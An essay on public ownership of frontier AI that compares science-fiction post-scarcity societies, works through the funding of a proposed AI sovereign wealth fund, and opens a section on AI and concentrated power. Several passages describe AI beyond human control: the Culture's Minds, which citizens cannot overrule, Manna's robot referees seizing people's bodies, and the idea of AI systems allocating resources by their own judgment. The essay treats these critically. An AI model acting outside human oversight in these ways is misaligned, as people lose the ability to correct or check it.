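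Several strong competitors are developing frontier AI, so the evidence weighs against nationalizing the whole industry. It weighs less against a single public laboratory that would have to compete with private rivals for users, much as the Canadian railway did. If one company came to dominate AI, the efficiency argument for private ownership would be weaker. None of this research covers a fund that holds a few percent of the shares without votes, which would leave the managers in place.

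### What opponents would do instead

Lincicome wants Congress to require the government to sell its stakes, but the Senate's pending defence bill would authorize the Pentagon until 2037 to buy shares in suppliers of critical minerals and some other materials. Holtz-Eakin has joined a coalition that wants Congress to remove this provision. He would instead use long-term purchase contracts, which give a supplier enough certainty to build a factory without making the government an owner.

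Contracts of this kind can secure a supply of minerals or chips, but they do not share the profits of AI with the public. The Competitive Enterprise Institute relies on competition and voluntary exchange for that. It expects that AI companies that have to compete will pass much of their gains to customers through lower prices and better products, and that new businesses will create jobs. The institute rejects a permanent system of payments, which it thinks would make people dependent on the state.

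This is a reasonable answer if most people keep their jobs, but lower prices are of little use to someone with no income. Opponents who accept that some redistribution may be necessary could support higher taxes on profits or consumption, which raise money without giving the government shareholder votes. The government would still have a financial interest in the companies' success, but the taxes would apply to every company, and officials would not have to choose which ones to own.

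## What science-fiction visions of post-scarcity assume about ownership

Proposals for public ownership of AI explain how a government would acquire shares or laboratories, but they seldom describe society decades later, if machines did most of the work and the state distributed the output. Novelists and screenwriters have described such societies in detail, and some AI executives cite them as models. These societies are usually called post-scarcity, meaning that most goods are so cheap to produce that nobody needs to ration them by price.

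Science fiction makes it easier to see what an ownership arrangement depends on, because a novelist has to fill in practical details that a bill can omit, such as what happens to someone who refuses to take part. But stories are not evidence that an arrangement would succeed or fail, because the novelist decides whether the machines work and whether the officials are honest.

### Six societies

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) is the oldest of the hopeful versions. A man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation owns all industry. The book sold nearly a million copies in ten years. *Star Trek*, which began on American television in 1966, centres on the United Federation of Planets, an alliance that includes Earth. Its people order meals and most objects from machines called replicators. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote a series about the Culture,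 a civilization of thirty trillion people who live alongside enormously powerful AIs called Minds. His essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how the civilization works.

The other three are warnings. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), American factories run almost without workers, and engineers and managers form the upper class. James S. A. Corey's novel series *The Expanse* shows an Earth where the United Nations keeps about half the population on minimal support called Basic. Brain's *Manna* (2003) contrasts two countries with similar robots. The United States houses its unemployed in windowless brown dormitories, while Australia gives each resident an equal share of what the robots make.

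| Society | What is abundant | Who owns or commands the machines | How a person gets a share | Refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Backward* | Ordinary goods, in return for 24 years' work | The nation owns them, and the president commands the workforce | Equal credit every year | Prison for refusing to work, but free emigration |
| The Federation | Whatever a replicator can make | Mostly unstated | By living there | People can leave, sometimes with bad feeling |
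| The Culture | Goods, energy and living space | Minds, which nobody owns | By living there | Anyone can leave, but loses the technology |
| *Player Piano* | Consumer goods | Private companies, whose managers coordinate production | Pay from the army or a public works corps | Only people who can outperform a machine have other work |
| *The Expanse* (Earth) | Basic food, housing and medicine | Companies and governments | Support in kind from the state | Training places and jobs are scarce |
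| *Manna* (United States) | Robot labour | The rich | A bunk and meals | Robots turn back anyone who walks too far |
| *Manna* (Australia) | Nearly everything, up to a weekly limit | A company in which each resident has one share | 1,000 credits a week | Newcomers must accept nine principles |

### The same machines under different owners

Abundance and equality do not have to arrive together. The sociologist Peter Frase made this point in Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011) and later expanded the essay into a book. He assumes that automation will continue until production needs very little labour. He then asks whether goods will be plentiful or scarce, since environmental damage could keep them scarce, and whether people will be equal or live in a hierarchy. Frase (2016), in *Four futures*, gives each combination a name:

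| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Frase uses "communism" to mean something like the Federation, not the Soviet Union, and "socialism" to mean sharing a limited supply fairly. Under exterminism, the rich have machines to do their work and no longer need everyone else, so they wall themselves off or worse. Frase calls the four futures "ideal types", according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*. They are deliberate simplifications and not forecasts.

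Rentism is the future most relevant to AI companies. It is named after economic rent, here meaning income from owning things, especially intellectual property. Frase first described it in a blog post about an "anti-Star Trek", where replicators exist but the law forbids anyone to copy a design without paying its owner. Making a cup of coffee costs almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is a licence fee. Customers need money for the fee, but most of their jobs have been automated. Frase noticed that the owners would eventually run out of customers. They might therefore support a basic income to keep people buying. An AI executive who favours a public wealth fund could have the same motive, and the payments would leave the owners in charge.

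Some societies in *Star Trek* have replicators but not equality. Manu Saadia, who wrote *Trekonomics* (2016), a book about the economics of the series, points out in an interview with Strange Horizons that the Cardassians, a militaristic people, have replicators and still strip-mine their colonies. The Ferengi, a species of traders, charge people to use theirs. Saadia concludes that the Federation made a political choice to let everyone use replicators.

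Frase's grid oversimplifies equality by not separating income from power. Bellamy's citizens have equal incomes, but some command and others obey. In *Player Piano* the upper class owes its position to test scores and engineering degrees more than to property. A government that owned AI could likewise pay everyone the same dividend while a few officials decided what the systems did, so equal income and equal power would need separate guarantees.

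### Who gives the orders

Bellamy's nation works like one enormous company. American firms merged until a few syndicates controlled each industry, and the public then combined these into one national trust. The president's main job is to command the workers, whom Bellamy calls an industrial army. Officers choose the lower ranks, and retired members of each trade elect its head. Workers cannot vote for president because Bellamy thinks this would endanger discipline, so people between 21 and 45 have no say in who directs most of the economy unless they belong to an exempt profession such as medicine or teaching.

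Dr. Leete, who explains the system in Bellamy's novel, says that officials cannot be corrupt because nobody is poor enough to take a bribe or rich enough to offer one. But Bellamy makes rank the main reward for hard work, and workers in the higher grades get first choice of tasks. An officer could still trade a promotion for loyalty, with no money involved. Abolishing private wealth would remove one motive for abusing power but leave rank as the strongest remaining one.

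Bellamy's vision is the closest of the six to full nationalization, although it covers farms and shops as well as advanced technology. Most supporters of state-run AI want something far smaller. Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, for instance, no single official would control both the laboratory and the utilities. Bellamy's president has no such limit. The only checks on him are an inspection service that answers to him and a Congress that reviews his record when his term ends.

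The Culture has no president and no laws. Any citizen can propose a vote on any subject, and everyone affected by the outcome, including machines, can take part. An AI usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as go-betweens, and the Culture tries to give the least power to the people who want it most. Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, but that real ones had always lacked the constant participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals. The seven-member commission in Senator Sanders's bill falls well short of that standard because it would vote on the public's behalf.

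The arrangement in Iain M. Banks's Culture works only if the Minds, its AIs, obey the citizens' votes. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says that the Minds govern the worlds where people live, and it finds "dark places" in this utopia. Banks partly concedes the point, writing that a starship's Mind will "at least pretend to listen" to its passengers. He thought it quite possible that real AIs would agree to help the civilization that built them, and that designers could encourage this. Citizens of the Culture do not own the Minds and have no obvious way to overrule them, so their comfort depends on the Minds' goodwill. Supporters of public ownership want legal control so that they do not have to rely on the goodwill of whoever runs the systems.

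*Player Piano* depicts an arrangement like several current proposals. An American official tells a visiting foreign ruler that his country is not communist, because the government does not own the machines. It taxes the part of industry's income that used to go to workers and redistributes it. Private managers keep control and coordinate production among themselves, and a giant computer calculates how much of everything the country needs. The public receives income but has no control over the machines. In material terms the arrangement succeeds, since people have houses, appliances and medical care.

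Vonnegut's objection is that displaced workers no longer feel useful. He worked in public relations at General Electric, where he had seen a computer-run machine cut turbine blades, and he thought the technology sensible but hard on people who got their dignity from their jobs. The government in the novel offers displaced workers places in the army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which sends far more men than necessary to fill potholes. This is a problem for O'Neill and colleagues, who prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income. They have much better work in mind, such as teaching, but a guaranteed job would give people a purpose only if they believed somebody needed the work.

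### How far the Federation has an economy

*Star Trek* gives little detail about who owns its machines. In the 1996 film *First Contact*, Captain Picard explains that money does not exist in the 24th century. The writers never fully worked out the economic system, so Saadia pieced it together from the episodes.

His central idea is that the Federation treats the replicator as a public good, which economists define as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Diehl's *Notes on Trekonomics* summarizes the argument as saying that once the replicator is a public good, the things it makes become public goods too. That is not quite right, because two people cannot drink the same cup of tea, but the replicator makes the next cup so cheap that nobody bothers to charge for it.

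Saadia's real-world model is GPS, the satellite navigation system that the American government owns and runs and that anyone with a receiver can use for free. He said on Economic Rockstar's *060* that opening it to the public in 1983 was one of President Reagan's best decisions. GPS is a good precedent for a state providing a technology directly instead of selling it and paying out the profits. It also began as a military system, which suggests that a project the state starts for defence can later serve everyone. But a GPS satellite sends out the same signal however many people use it, while an AI system uses chips and electricity for every answer. A public AI system would therefore need a budget that grew with its use, or a limit on each person's use.

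The Federation still has a limited economy because things that replicators cannot make keep their value. It keeps an account for trade with the Ferengi, whose currency, latinum, cannot be replicated. Starship commands are also scarce, and the Federation fills them through entrance exams and promotion. Its citizens compete for rank and reputation, which are positional goods, so their supply cannot grow with output. The state, or at least its fleet, decides who gets some of the most desirable of these goods.

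To a sceptic, the Federation in Star Trek can look like a benign planned economy rather than a society without an economy. Econlib (2017), a free-market website, said it often gives the impression of "the Soviet Union turned good". The comparison is unfair to a society with free speech and no shortages, but the series does take for granted how decisions about energy, land and ships are made. Viewers see the results, but almost never see who made the decisions or what their opponents said.

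### What gives a person a claim

Bellamy gives the fullest moral argument for equal shares. Dr. Leete says that about nine-tenths of what a worker produces comes from knowledge and machinery left by earlier generations. In his view, everyone inherited these, including people too ill to work, so all are "co-heirs". Sanders and the law professors behind his bill make a similar argument based on the writing used to train AI models. Bellamy's argument is broader because it does not depend on copying, so it would also apply to a robot company that had never used anyone's novel.

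It also has the same problem with national borders. If the knowledge belongs to the human race, a person's share should not depend on nationality, but each of Bellamy's nations provides only for its own residents. He partly deals with this by letting anyone move and having the two countries settle the cost. When a 21-year-old Englishman moves to America, for instance, America compensates England for his upbringing and education. None of the American proposals for AI dividends explains what a resident would keep after moving abroad.

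Equal shares do not stay equal if people can save and trade them, as Meade showed for private property. Bellamy's citizens therefore cannot transfer their credit to one another, and whatever they have not spent by the end of the year normally goes back to the nation. They do not need to save, because the nation supports them and their children for life, but they have nothing of their own to live on if they quarrel with it. Meade valued private property because it lets a person stand up to an official, and Bellamy's citizens have given up that protection in return for equality.

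In *Manna*, people buy their shares. Eric Renson, the founder of the Australian project, raises $1 trillion by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each, and no one can use more than one. He spends about $600 billion, or $600 a person, on everything that a billion people need to support themselves, including $250 billion worth of land. Anthropic alone has promised to spend more than $600 billion on AI. The price in the story is set to suit the plot, and whether real gains from AI could support everyone is a separate question.

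Brain's narrator, Jacob, escapes the dormitories because his father once bought two shares in his name. His roommate Burt gets out only because Jacob is unmarried and gives him the second share. Millions of others stay behind. The society treats its members equally, but membership went to people whose families had money to invest at the right time. Bostrom's open global investment has the same problem unless somebody buys shares for the poor.

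*The Expanse* depicts universal provision that is also stingy. People on Basic get food, housing and medical care instead of cash, so they cannot save towards a course or a business. The state rations training as well. In the television series, a visiting marine from Mars meets a man who signed up for medical training in his teens and is still waiting in middle age. Giving people services protects them from hunger and high prices, but it also lets officials decide which needs count. A small cash payment on top of Basic would have changed that man's choices more than better food would.

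### Refusing to take part

Most of the hopeful visions treat people who refuse to take part unpleasantly. Bellamy's Dr. Leete at first calls work "a matter of course" and says the idea of compulsion has died out. He later mentions that anyone who is fit for duty and keeps refusing it is held in solitary confinement on bread and water until he agrees. Citizens are free to emigrate, but the great nations of Europe, along with Australia, Mexico and parts of South America, have adopted the same industrial army system.

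None of the current proposals for AI includes forced labour, partly for technical reasons. Everyone has to work in Bellamy's society because people still have to operate the machines. If AI did the work, a government would have no economic reason to compel anyone. It would also have less reason to keep people content, because it would not depend on their labour and strikes would not threaten it.

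Brain takes that possibility to its conclusion in his American dormitories. Residents can walk outside whenever they like, but at an invisible boundary two polite robots give an excuse, such as a rabid dog, and tell them to turn round. Anyone who carries on gets an injection and wakes up in bed. The rich control the government, the army and the robots, and elections continue only with candidates the rich have approved. Public housing and meals therefore don't show that the public holds power, because private owners can control the state that provides them.

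The machines in the Australian half, which is meant as the alternative, have even more control over people. Residents have a computer implanted in the spine that records everything they see and do, and robot referees watch the recordings live. If a person seems about to hit someone with a bat, a referee disconnects that person's brain from their muscles and takes over their body. Brain presents this as a cure for crime. Barker, a reviewer who liked the early chapters, found many of the later ideas "downright creepy".

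The two halves differ in who makes the rules. When Jacob asks where the rules come from, his guide says that everyone helps make them. He also asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning the whole population into zombies. She replies that nobody can reprogram the machines, because they think consciously and have a stricter moral code than most humans. Her answer relies on a hope about the technology, and it offers residents no protection if that hope turns out to be wrong, because the referees already have access to their muscles.

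The Culture treats dissenters best. Banks says that nothing in it is compulsory. Murderers get treatment and a drone that follows them for life, and people who crave power usually end up in elaborate games. Anyone may leave, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and its foreign service watches them to make sure they do not dominate a less advanced world. Whole habitats can also leave. When the Culture voted to go to war, millions of ships and hundreds of artificial worlds declared themselves neutral, and many never fully returned.

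That freedom depends on having somewhere to go. Banks calculates that the matter in an Earth-sized planet could make 1,500 ring-shaped habitats with a combined 30,000 times Earth's surface area. A group that disliked its neighbours could therefore build a new world. People who disliked a national AI system would instead have to find another country that would admit them, and would probably lose their dividend.

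The Federation is less relaxed about people leaving than its reputation suggests. In *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, it cedes some of its colonies to the Cardassians by treaty, and settlers who refuse to move take up arms as the Maquis. A Starfleet officer who joins them complains that the Federation hunts them only because they left, and that "nobody leaves paradise". He is biased, and the Maquis do attack people, but his complaint raises the question of whether people who reject a generous state's terms keep any claim on what it provides.

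### The transition that the stories skip

Bellamy's narrator sleeps through the change. Dr. Leete tells him that it involved no violence, because the large corporations had already shown that central management worked and public opinion was ready. The shareholders apparently gave up everything they owned without a serious fight. Brain's Australia begins with an inventor who raises a trillion dollars but does not keep power for himself. The Australian public later merges the rest of the country with his project.

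Banks is more candid in saying that the founding of the Culture was difficult, though he leaves the story untold. In his theory of how it could happen, ships and habitats in space must be nearly self-sufficient, so a distant government or company would struggle to control them. Rebels might lose many times, but they "need only triumph once".

This argument has two weak points. The first is that an empire with AIs as capable and loyal as the Minds might also need to win only once. The second is that the theory depends on life in space. On a planet, as Banks says, the stronger force can surround an enclave and usually prevails. Today's AI systems are similarly vulnerable because they run in large buildings that need power and a steady flow of chips, and a government or company can cut off either.

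*Star Trek* shows some of the bad years before post-scarcity. Its Federation comes after a nuclear world war, and a 1995 episode of *Deep Space Nine* visits San Francisco in 2024, where the city keeps jobless people in a walled district with too little food. A riot there eventually leads the country to change its policy. The district resembles the dormitories in *Manna*, but the writers could give it a different ending because they had already decided that the Federation would exist.

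The warnings also rest on assumptions, though they can seem more realistic because they spend more time on how things go wrong. *Player Piano* assumes that most people could not find a purpose outside paid work, though many retired people do. *The Expanse* never fully explains why a civilization that can settle the asteroid belt cannot train more doctors. Brain's story assumes that American voters lose all influence before they use it to demand better housing. The assumption that citizens are helpless deserves as much suspicion as the Culture's assumption that machines will be kind.

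### What AI leaders take from the stories

Elon Musk cites the Culture more often than any other AI executive does. SpaceX named two of its floating landing platforms, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. In June 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described best. In November 2023 he recommended the books to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, as the best picture of a good future with AI. Two years later he told an investment forum in Washington that AI and robots would make work optional and money irrelevant, and mentioned the Culture again.

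Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ended his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by discussing *The Player of Games*, a novel in which a man from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game that decides who rules there. Amodei used this to illustrate that fairness and cooperation can win even under rules that favour ruthlessness. He was less sure about the economy. He suggested that a large basic income might be a small part of the answer, and that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. The second idea is quite close to rule by Minds, and Amodei does not say who would own the systems.

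Officials have been more selective about these visions, or openly hostile to them. In January 2026, Musk talked about making *Star Trek* real as he welcomed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to SpaceX's base in Texas. Hegseth repeated the phrase and then spoke about AI for the armed forces, but neither man proposed abolishing money. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in June 2025 that the left imagined a future in which people stopped working and lived on government benefits, and called this a fantasy that would not happen. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people in the industry expect a post-scarcity economy, and that critics think this may be overstated.

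Critics who know the stories usually object to what the executives leave out. Saadia says that more gadgets will not produce the Federation, because sharing them is a political matter. In an interview published after his death in 2013, Banks asked whether the Culture's libertarian admirers had missed that it has no private property or money. He also writes in his essay that the Culture's founders broke away from businesses as well as nation-states. Musk, by contrast, held most of the shareholder votes going into SpaceX's stock-market listing.

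A founder may need control to build the machines, and some founders may sincerely intend to give it up once the machines exist. But none of the six stories shows an owner doing this under pressure from rivals, investors or a government that wants the machines for itself. Renson comes closest, but Brain never makes him choose between his principles and his company.

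## Whether the gains would pay for universal provision

A government would have to pay for universal provision out of what AI companies earn, and it cannot assume, as novelists can, that the machines produce enough for everyone. The current proposals would raise very different amounts.

### What each person would receive

Senator Sanders's fund would hold shares worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of their value, or $350 billion, each year. Split among roughly 342 million US residents, that is about $1,020 each, or $20 a week, which is consistent with his figure of $1,000 a year.

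Smaller stakes would pay much less. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is a large sum for one government department but small when divided among a whole population. The table uses an assumed payout of 5% a year in every case.

| Holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per resident |
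|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $3 billion | $9 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| A fund that could pay a basic income | $64 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $9,400 |

The basic income in the last row is $12,000 a year for each adult. Nayebi (2025) uses this amount as a benchmark in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* and puts its cost at 11% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. The $64 trillion figure is based on 2024 GDP. At the economy's present size, the fund would have to be about ten times as large as the one Sanders proposes. Even a fund that large would pay each adult $1,000 a month, which is below the official poverty line for someone who lives alone.

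Sanders presents the $1,000 as a beginning. His office expects the fund could later support a decent standard of living for everyone if AI companies keep growing. If the fund grew by 10% a year after payouts, it would take 24 years to grow tenfold, and the target would rise with GDP in the meantime. The companies behind it would then be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, an interviewer asked how much $1,000 would help if AI permanently changed the economy, and Sanders answered that the public's half of the board seats mattered more.

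### Which companies make up the $7 trillion

If $7 trillion is half the value of the AI businesses, their total value is $14 trillion. Neither *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, nor the official summary of the bill lists the companies included in this total.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about a fifth of the $14 trillion, so the rest must come from other companies, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion in March, and people familiar with Anthropic's listing expected a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. A half stake in each company would pay each resident between $170 and $210 a year.

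This matters because the bill takes shares only in the AI business. Amazon's retail business and Microsoft's office software would stay with their present owners. If the estimate includes the full value of such companies, it is too high. If the other companies are worth $11 trillion and 40% of that comes from business unrelated to AI, the fund would be worth $4.8 trillion and the yearly payment would be about $700.

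### Where the cash would come from

Owning shares in AI companies would not by itself give a government the cash to pay for universal provision. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, asks how a fund would earn income from companies that need all their cash to grow. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, reports that when reporters asked Sanders a similar question, he replied "We will see what happens".

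The U.S. Senate bill only authorizes the yearly payout, so Congress would still have to pass a law to spend the money. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. This wording only prevents a payout from forcing a sale, though Axios reads it as a ban on selling the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list dividends, regular share sales, borrowing and derivatives as possible sources of cash.

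A company pays the same dividend on every ordinary share, so private owners would receive a dollar for every dollar that went to the public. To send the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, which is more than the United States is likely to invest in AI in 2026. Anthropic could contribute little. It had operating losses of $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Mint reports that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, while OpenAI's losses grew. A 5% dividend on a $1.5 trillion valuation would cost Anthropic $75 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic held $112 billion in cash in June, which investors had supplied to build AI.

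Chip makers and cloud companies earn large profits, but not necessarily enough to pay out 5% of their market value each year. A company valued at 30 times its yearly profit earns 3.3% of its market value a year, so it could not pay 5% even if it stopped investing altogether.

Selling shares would raise the money sooner. The fund could sell regularly for a few years at most without losing influence, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz think its stake would be large enough to avoid that problem. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The bill would not replace the shares sold, because after the first payment it taxes only newly issued shares. The fund's dollar value would hold steady if share prices rose 5.3% a year. The fund would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares annually, more than four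 times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic sold in its record listing in November.

The government could keep the shares and borrow against them. If it borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% interest, it would owe $4.2 trillion after ten years. This would work if the shares gained more than the interest cost. If they did not, taxpayers would owe the difference, and Sanders's assurance that the public cannot lose money would be wrong.

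Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset. For example, the fund might sell investors the right to buy some of the shares it holds later at a fixed price. It would receive a fee immediately but give up any gain above that price, and the hope of such gains is the main reason to own the shares.

All of these methods depend on future profits. Investors buy shares or lend against them because they expect the companies to earn money eventually, so a fund can make payments earlier but cannot make up for profits that never arrive.

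### A fund that holds one industry

The falls in share prices in autumn 2026 suggest how such a fund would behave in a slump. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which includes companies from many industries, was about 12% below its October record on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

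If Sanders's fund had fallen as far as the chip index, it would have shrunk from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion, and the yearly payment would have dropped from $1,020 to about $770. The bill would delay part of the cut by averaging the fund's month-end values over the year. A five-year average would have reduced the next payment by only 5%, to about $970, with further cuts if prices did not recover.

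Paying out a fixed percentage protects the fund, because it never has to sell more than 5% of its shares in a bad year, but the recipients then bear the loss. Someone with a job could manage with $250 less a year, whereas a person living on a $12,000 payment would lose $3,000.

A broader fund would be steadier, though an American one would still be exposed to AI. Eight large technology companies with AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its briefing also describes how mass job losses could hurt share prices, because displaced workers would spend less, the businesses that sell to them would earn less, and more borrowers would default. The fund might then lose value when people needed it most, even though AI was doing the work they used to do.

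### Large benefits without large profits

AI could make people much better off without making its developers very profitable. A company's profit is only the part of the benefit it can charge for, minus its costs, and competition limits how much it can charge.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same performance cost 0.04 cents a question, so a developer would have to answer 750 times as many questions to earn the same revenue.

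So far, demand has grown fast enough to make up for this. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, partly because customers pay for newer models that can do more. But the company keeps that advantage only as long as its models stay ahead of cheaper ones.

Anthropic's prospectus puts the value of the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion a year. If AI did all of it for a tenth of the price, AI companies would take in $4 trillion a year and their customers would save $36 trillion. If a quarter of the revenue were profit, a fund that owned half of the companies would be entitled to $500 billion, or about $1,460 for each American. The customers' savings would be 72 times the fund's share. Some would reach households as lower prices, and some would become profit for the firms that had replaced their workers.

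A government that wants a large dividend from AI companies has a reason to tolerate high prices. If it encourages competition instead, it has to raise the money elsewhere, for example through taxes on consumption or on the profits of all companies.

### Two models of an automated economy

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before a government could pay for the $12,000 basic income out of AI income. In the model, the economy is a collection of tasks. Machines can do 42% of them, people do the rest, and no new kinds of work appear. Running AI and complying with regulations use up 60% of the income from automation, and the public takes a share of what remains, through taxes or ownership. At present that share is 14.5%, roughly the rate at which companies actually pay federal income tax.

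Under these assumptions, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive. If the public took a third of the income, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times. Nayebi concludes that a moderate public share achieves most of what is possible, and that full nationalization would add less.

However, the result for the present tax rate cannot be right. The public would collect 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, so even if automated capital earned all national income, the government would receive only 5.8% of GDP, about half the cost of the basic income. The table shows the same check for larger public shares. The threshold for full ownership follows from Nayebi's formula.

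| Public share of AI income after costs | Most the public could collect, as a share of GDP | Productivity threshold | Share of national income that automated capital must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.8% | 5.6 times | 190%, which is impossible |
| 33% | 13.2% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 100% | 40% | 1.6 times | 28% |

The public share therefore matters more than Nayebi suggests. With a one-third share, the basic income is affordable only if automated capital receives 83% of national income, whereas workers now receive more than half. Full ownership would greatly reduce that percentage, provided that the state runs the companies as well as private owners would. A payment of about $5,500 per adult, or 5% of GDP, is more realistic. With a one-third share, it would require automated capital to receive 38% of national income.

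The productivity thresholds deserve less weight than the budget figures because, in the published formula, doubling AI's productivity with the same workers and machines lowers the economy's total output, when it should raise it.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world while machines take over nearly all tasks. Every payment goes to someone in the simulation, so money cannot appear from nowhere. In the main version, the owners of AI models keep a quarter of the value of cognitive work as economic rent, which is about 13% of the economy's output. Wossnig assumed the size of this rent, based on studies of markups at dominant companies. It could reach a quarter or half of output if AI companies gained more pricing power or displaced other firms.

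The simulated governments stay solvent when their taxes cover their promised spending, regardless of what they own. Two of them hold shares in companies but try to pay for a basic income with a 15% income tax, and their debts grow without limit. Another taxes income at 30%, stays solvent and gradually uses its surpluses to buy most of the country's business capital.

How much a public fund earns also depends on which assets it owns. When Wossnig models AI and robots separately, competition drives the return on the machines to about zero, and the lasting profit goes to the owners of the AI models. A fund that held mostly data centres and robot factories might therefore earn very little.

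In a country that imports its AI, a 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output, about a third of the cost of Nayebi's basic income. A government that took the entire economic rent from AI could barely cover that cost, and AI companies would then have little reason to supply the country. When Wossnig allows for companies offering less in response to taxes on the rent, output falls by about a fifth. If competition from free models eliminates the rent, the tax revenue disappears too.

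### What would stay scarce

Some services could soon be almost free to provide. Answering 100 science questions a day for every US resident would cost about $5 billion a year, or $15 a person, at four hundredths of a cent per question. Longer jobs that AI agents do by themselves cost far more, but a government could already afford to give everyone basic access to AI. Housing everyone would be harder to afford, because cheaper computing does not create more land.

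Suppose 1,500 households want to live in a district with 1,000 flats. If each household receives an extra $1,000 a month, 500 still have to live somewhere else, and landlords can raise the rent because tenants are bidding against one another. Extra cash helps more where builders can add homes. The government could tax the value of the land and pay the proceeds back to residents. Public flats would protect the tenants who got them, but officials would have to choose those tenants by need, lottery or waiting list.

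Energy supply can grow, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and data centres compete with households for electricity. Until supply catches up, a fixed allowance of cheap power would protect a poor household better than a cash payment that buys less when prices rise. Someone would still have to pay for the allowance, through taxes or higher prices for everyone else.

Care can become more expensive even as most goods get cheaper. Nayebi's model includes this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease. A nurse can bathe only so many patients a day, but hospitals have to match what nurses could earn elsewhere, and those wages rise as other industries become more productive. This assumes that the better-paid jobs still exist. If AI removes them, more people will look for work in care, and wages there may fall. A basic income would push wages up by reducing the number of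 people who want to work. In an American trial that Wossnig cites, payments of $1,000 a month reduced the share of people working or looking for work by two to four percentage points. If too few people want to work in care, cash or a legal right to care will do little to help people get it.

Positional goods, such as the best seats in a theatre or places at the most selective university, would stay scarce even if other goods became abundant. An equal payment to everyone would not change who can outbid whom for them, and the state cannot supply more of them. It can only replace price with another way of deciding who gets them, such as an exam or a lottery.

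Cash therefore works best for things that producers can easily make more of, because people know what they need and extra demand brings extra supply. Provision in kind is better for essentials whose supply is slow to expand, as long as the state can find the builders, nurses and electricity needed to provide them.

### When the sums would work

A payment of about $1,000 a year is feasible if AI companies keep roughly the value that Sanders assumes and the fund sells shares. Funding a full basic income from AI profits is much harder, because the companies would have to earn a large part of national income and keep earning it despite competition, and the public would have to take at least a third without driving investment away. If competition passes most of the gains to users, shares in the developers will contribute little and the money will have to come from broad taxes.

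Economic growth would make a fixed standard of living easier to afford. If the economy doubled in size, $12,000 for each adult would cost 5.5% of GDP instead of 11%. With a one-third public share in Nayebi's model, automated capital would then have to earn 42% of national income, rather than 83%. This holds only if $12,000 still buys the same standard of living, which depends heavily on rents and the cost of care.

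The money also has to arrive by the time people need it. Wossnig reports that the leading AI developers do not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030, while job losses could come sooner. Schena points out that no current rule directs income from the government's existing shareholdings to people harmed by AI. Until AI profits arrive and Congress decides how to spend them, support for displaced workers would have to come from ordinary taxes or borrowing.

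## How control of frontier AI could become control of the state

If AI companies earned enough to support everyone, whoever controlled them would hold political power as well as money. Some supporters of public ownership want to take that power from a few executives, while opponents fear that a president would get it. Both sides worry about power concentration, in which one person or a small group can make decisions that nobody else can check or reverse.

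### Why rulers have needed their people

Every ruler depends on other people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and guard the palace. Any of them can work slowly, leak a document, go on strike or refuse to shoot. Few ever do, but a ruler who knows they might has a reason to treat them tolerably.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' dependence on people's work and cooperation may have done more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. States that needed skilled workers built schools, and states that needed willing soldiers extended political rights. Collecting taxes is practical only because most people pay without resisting. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

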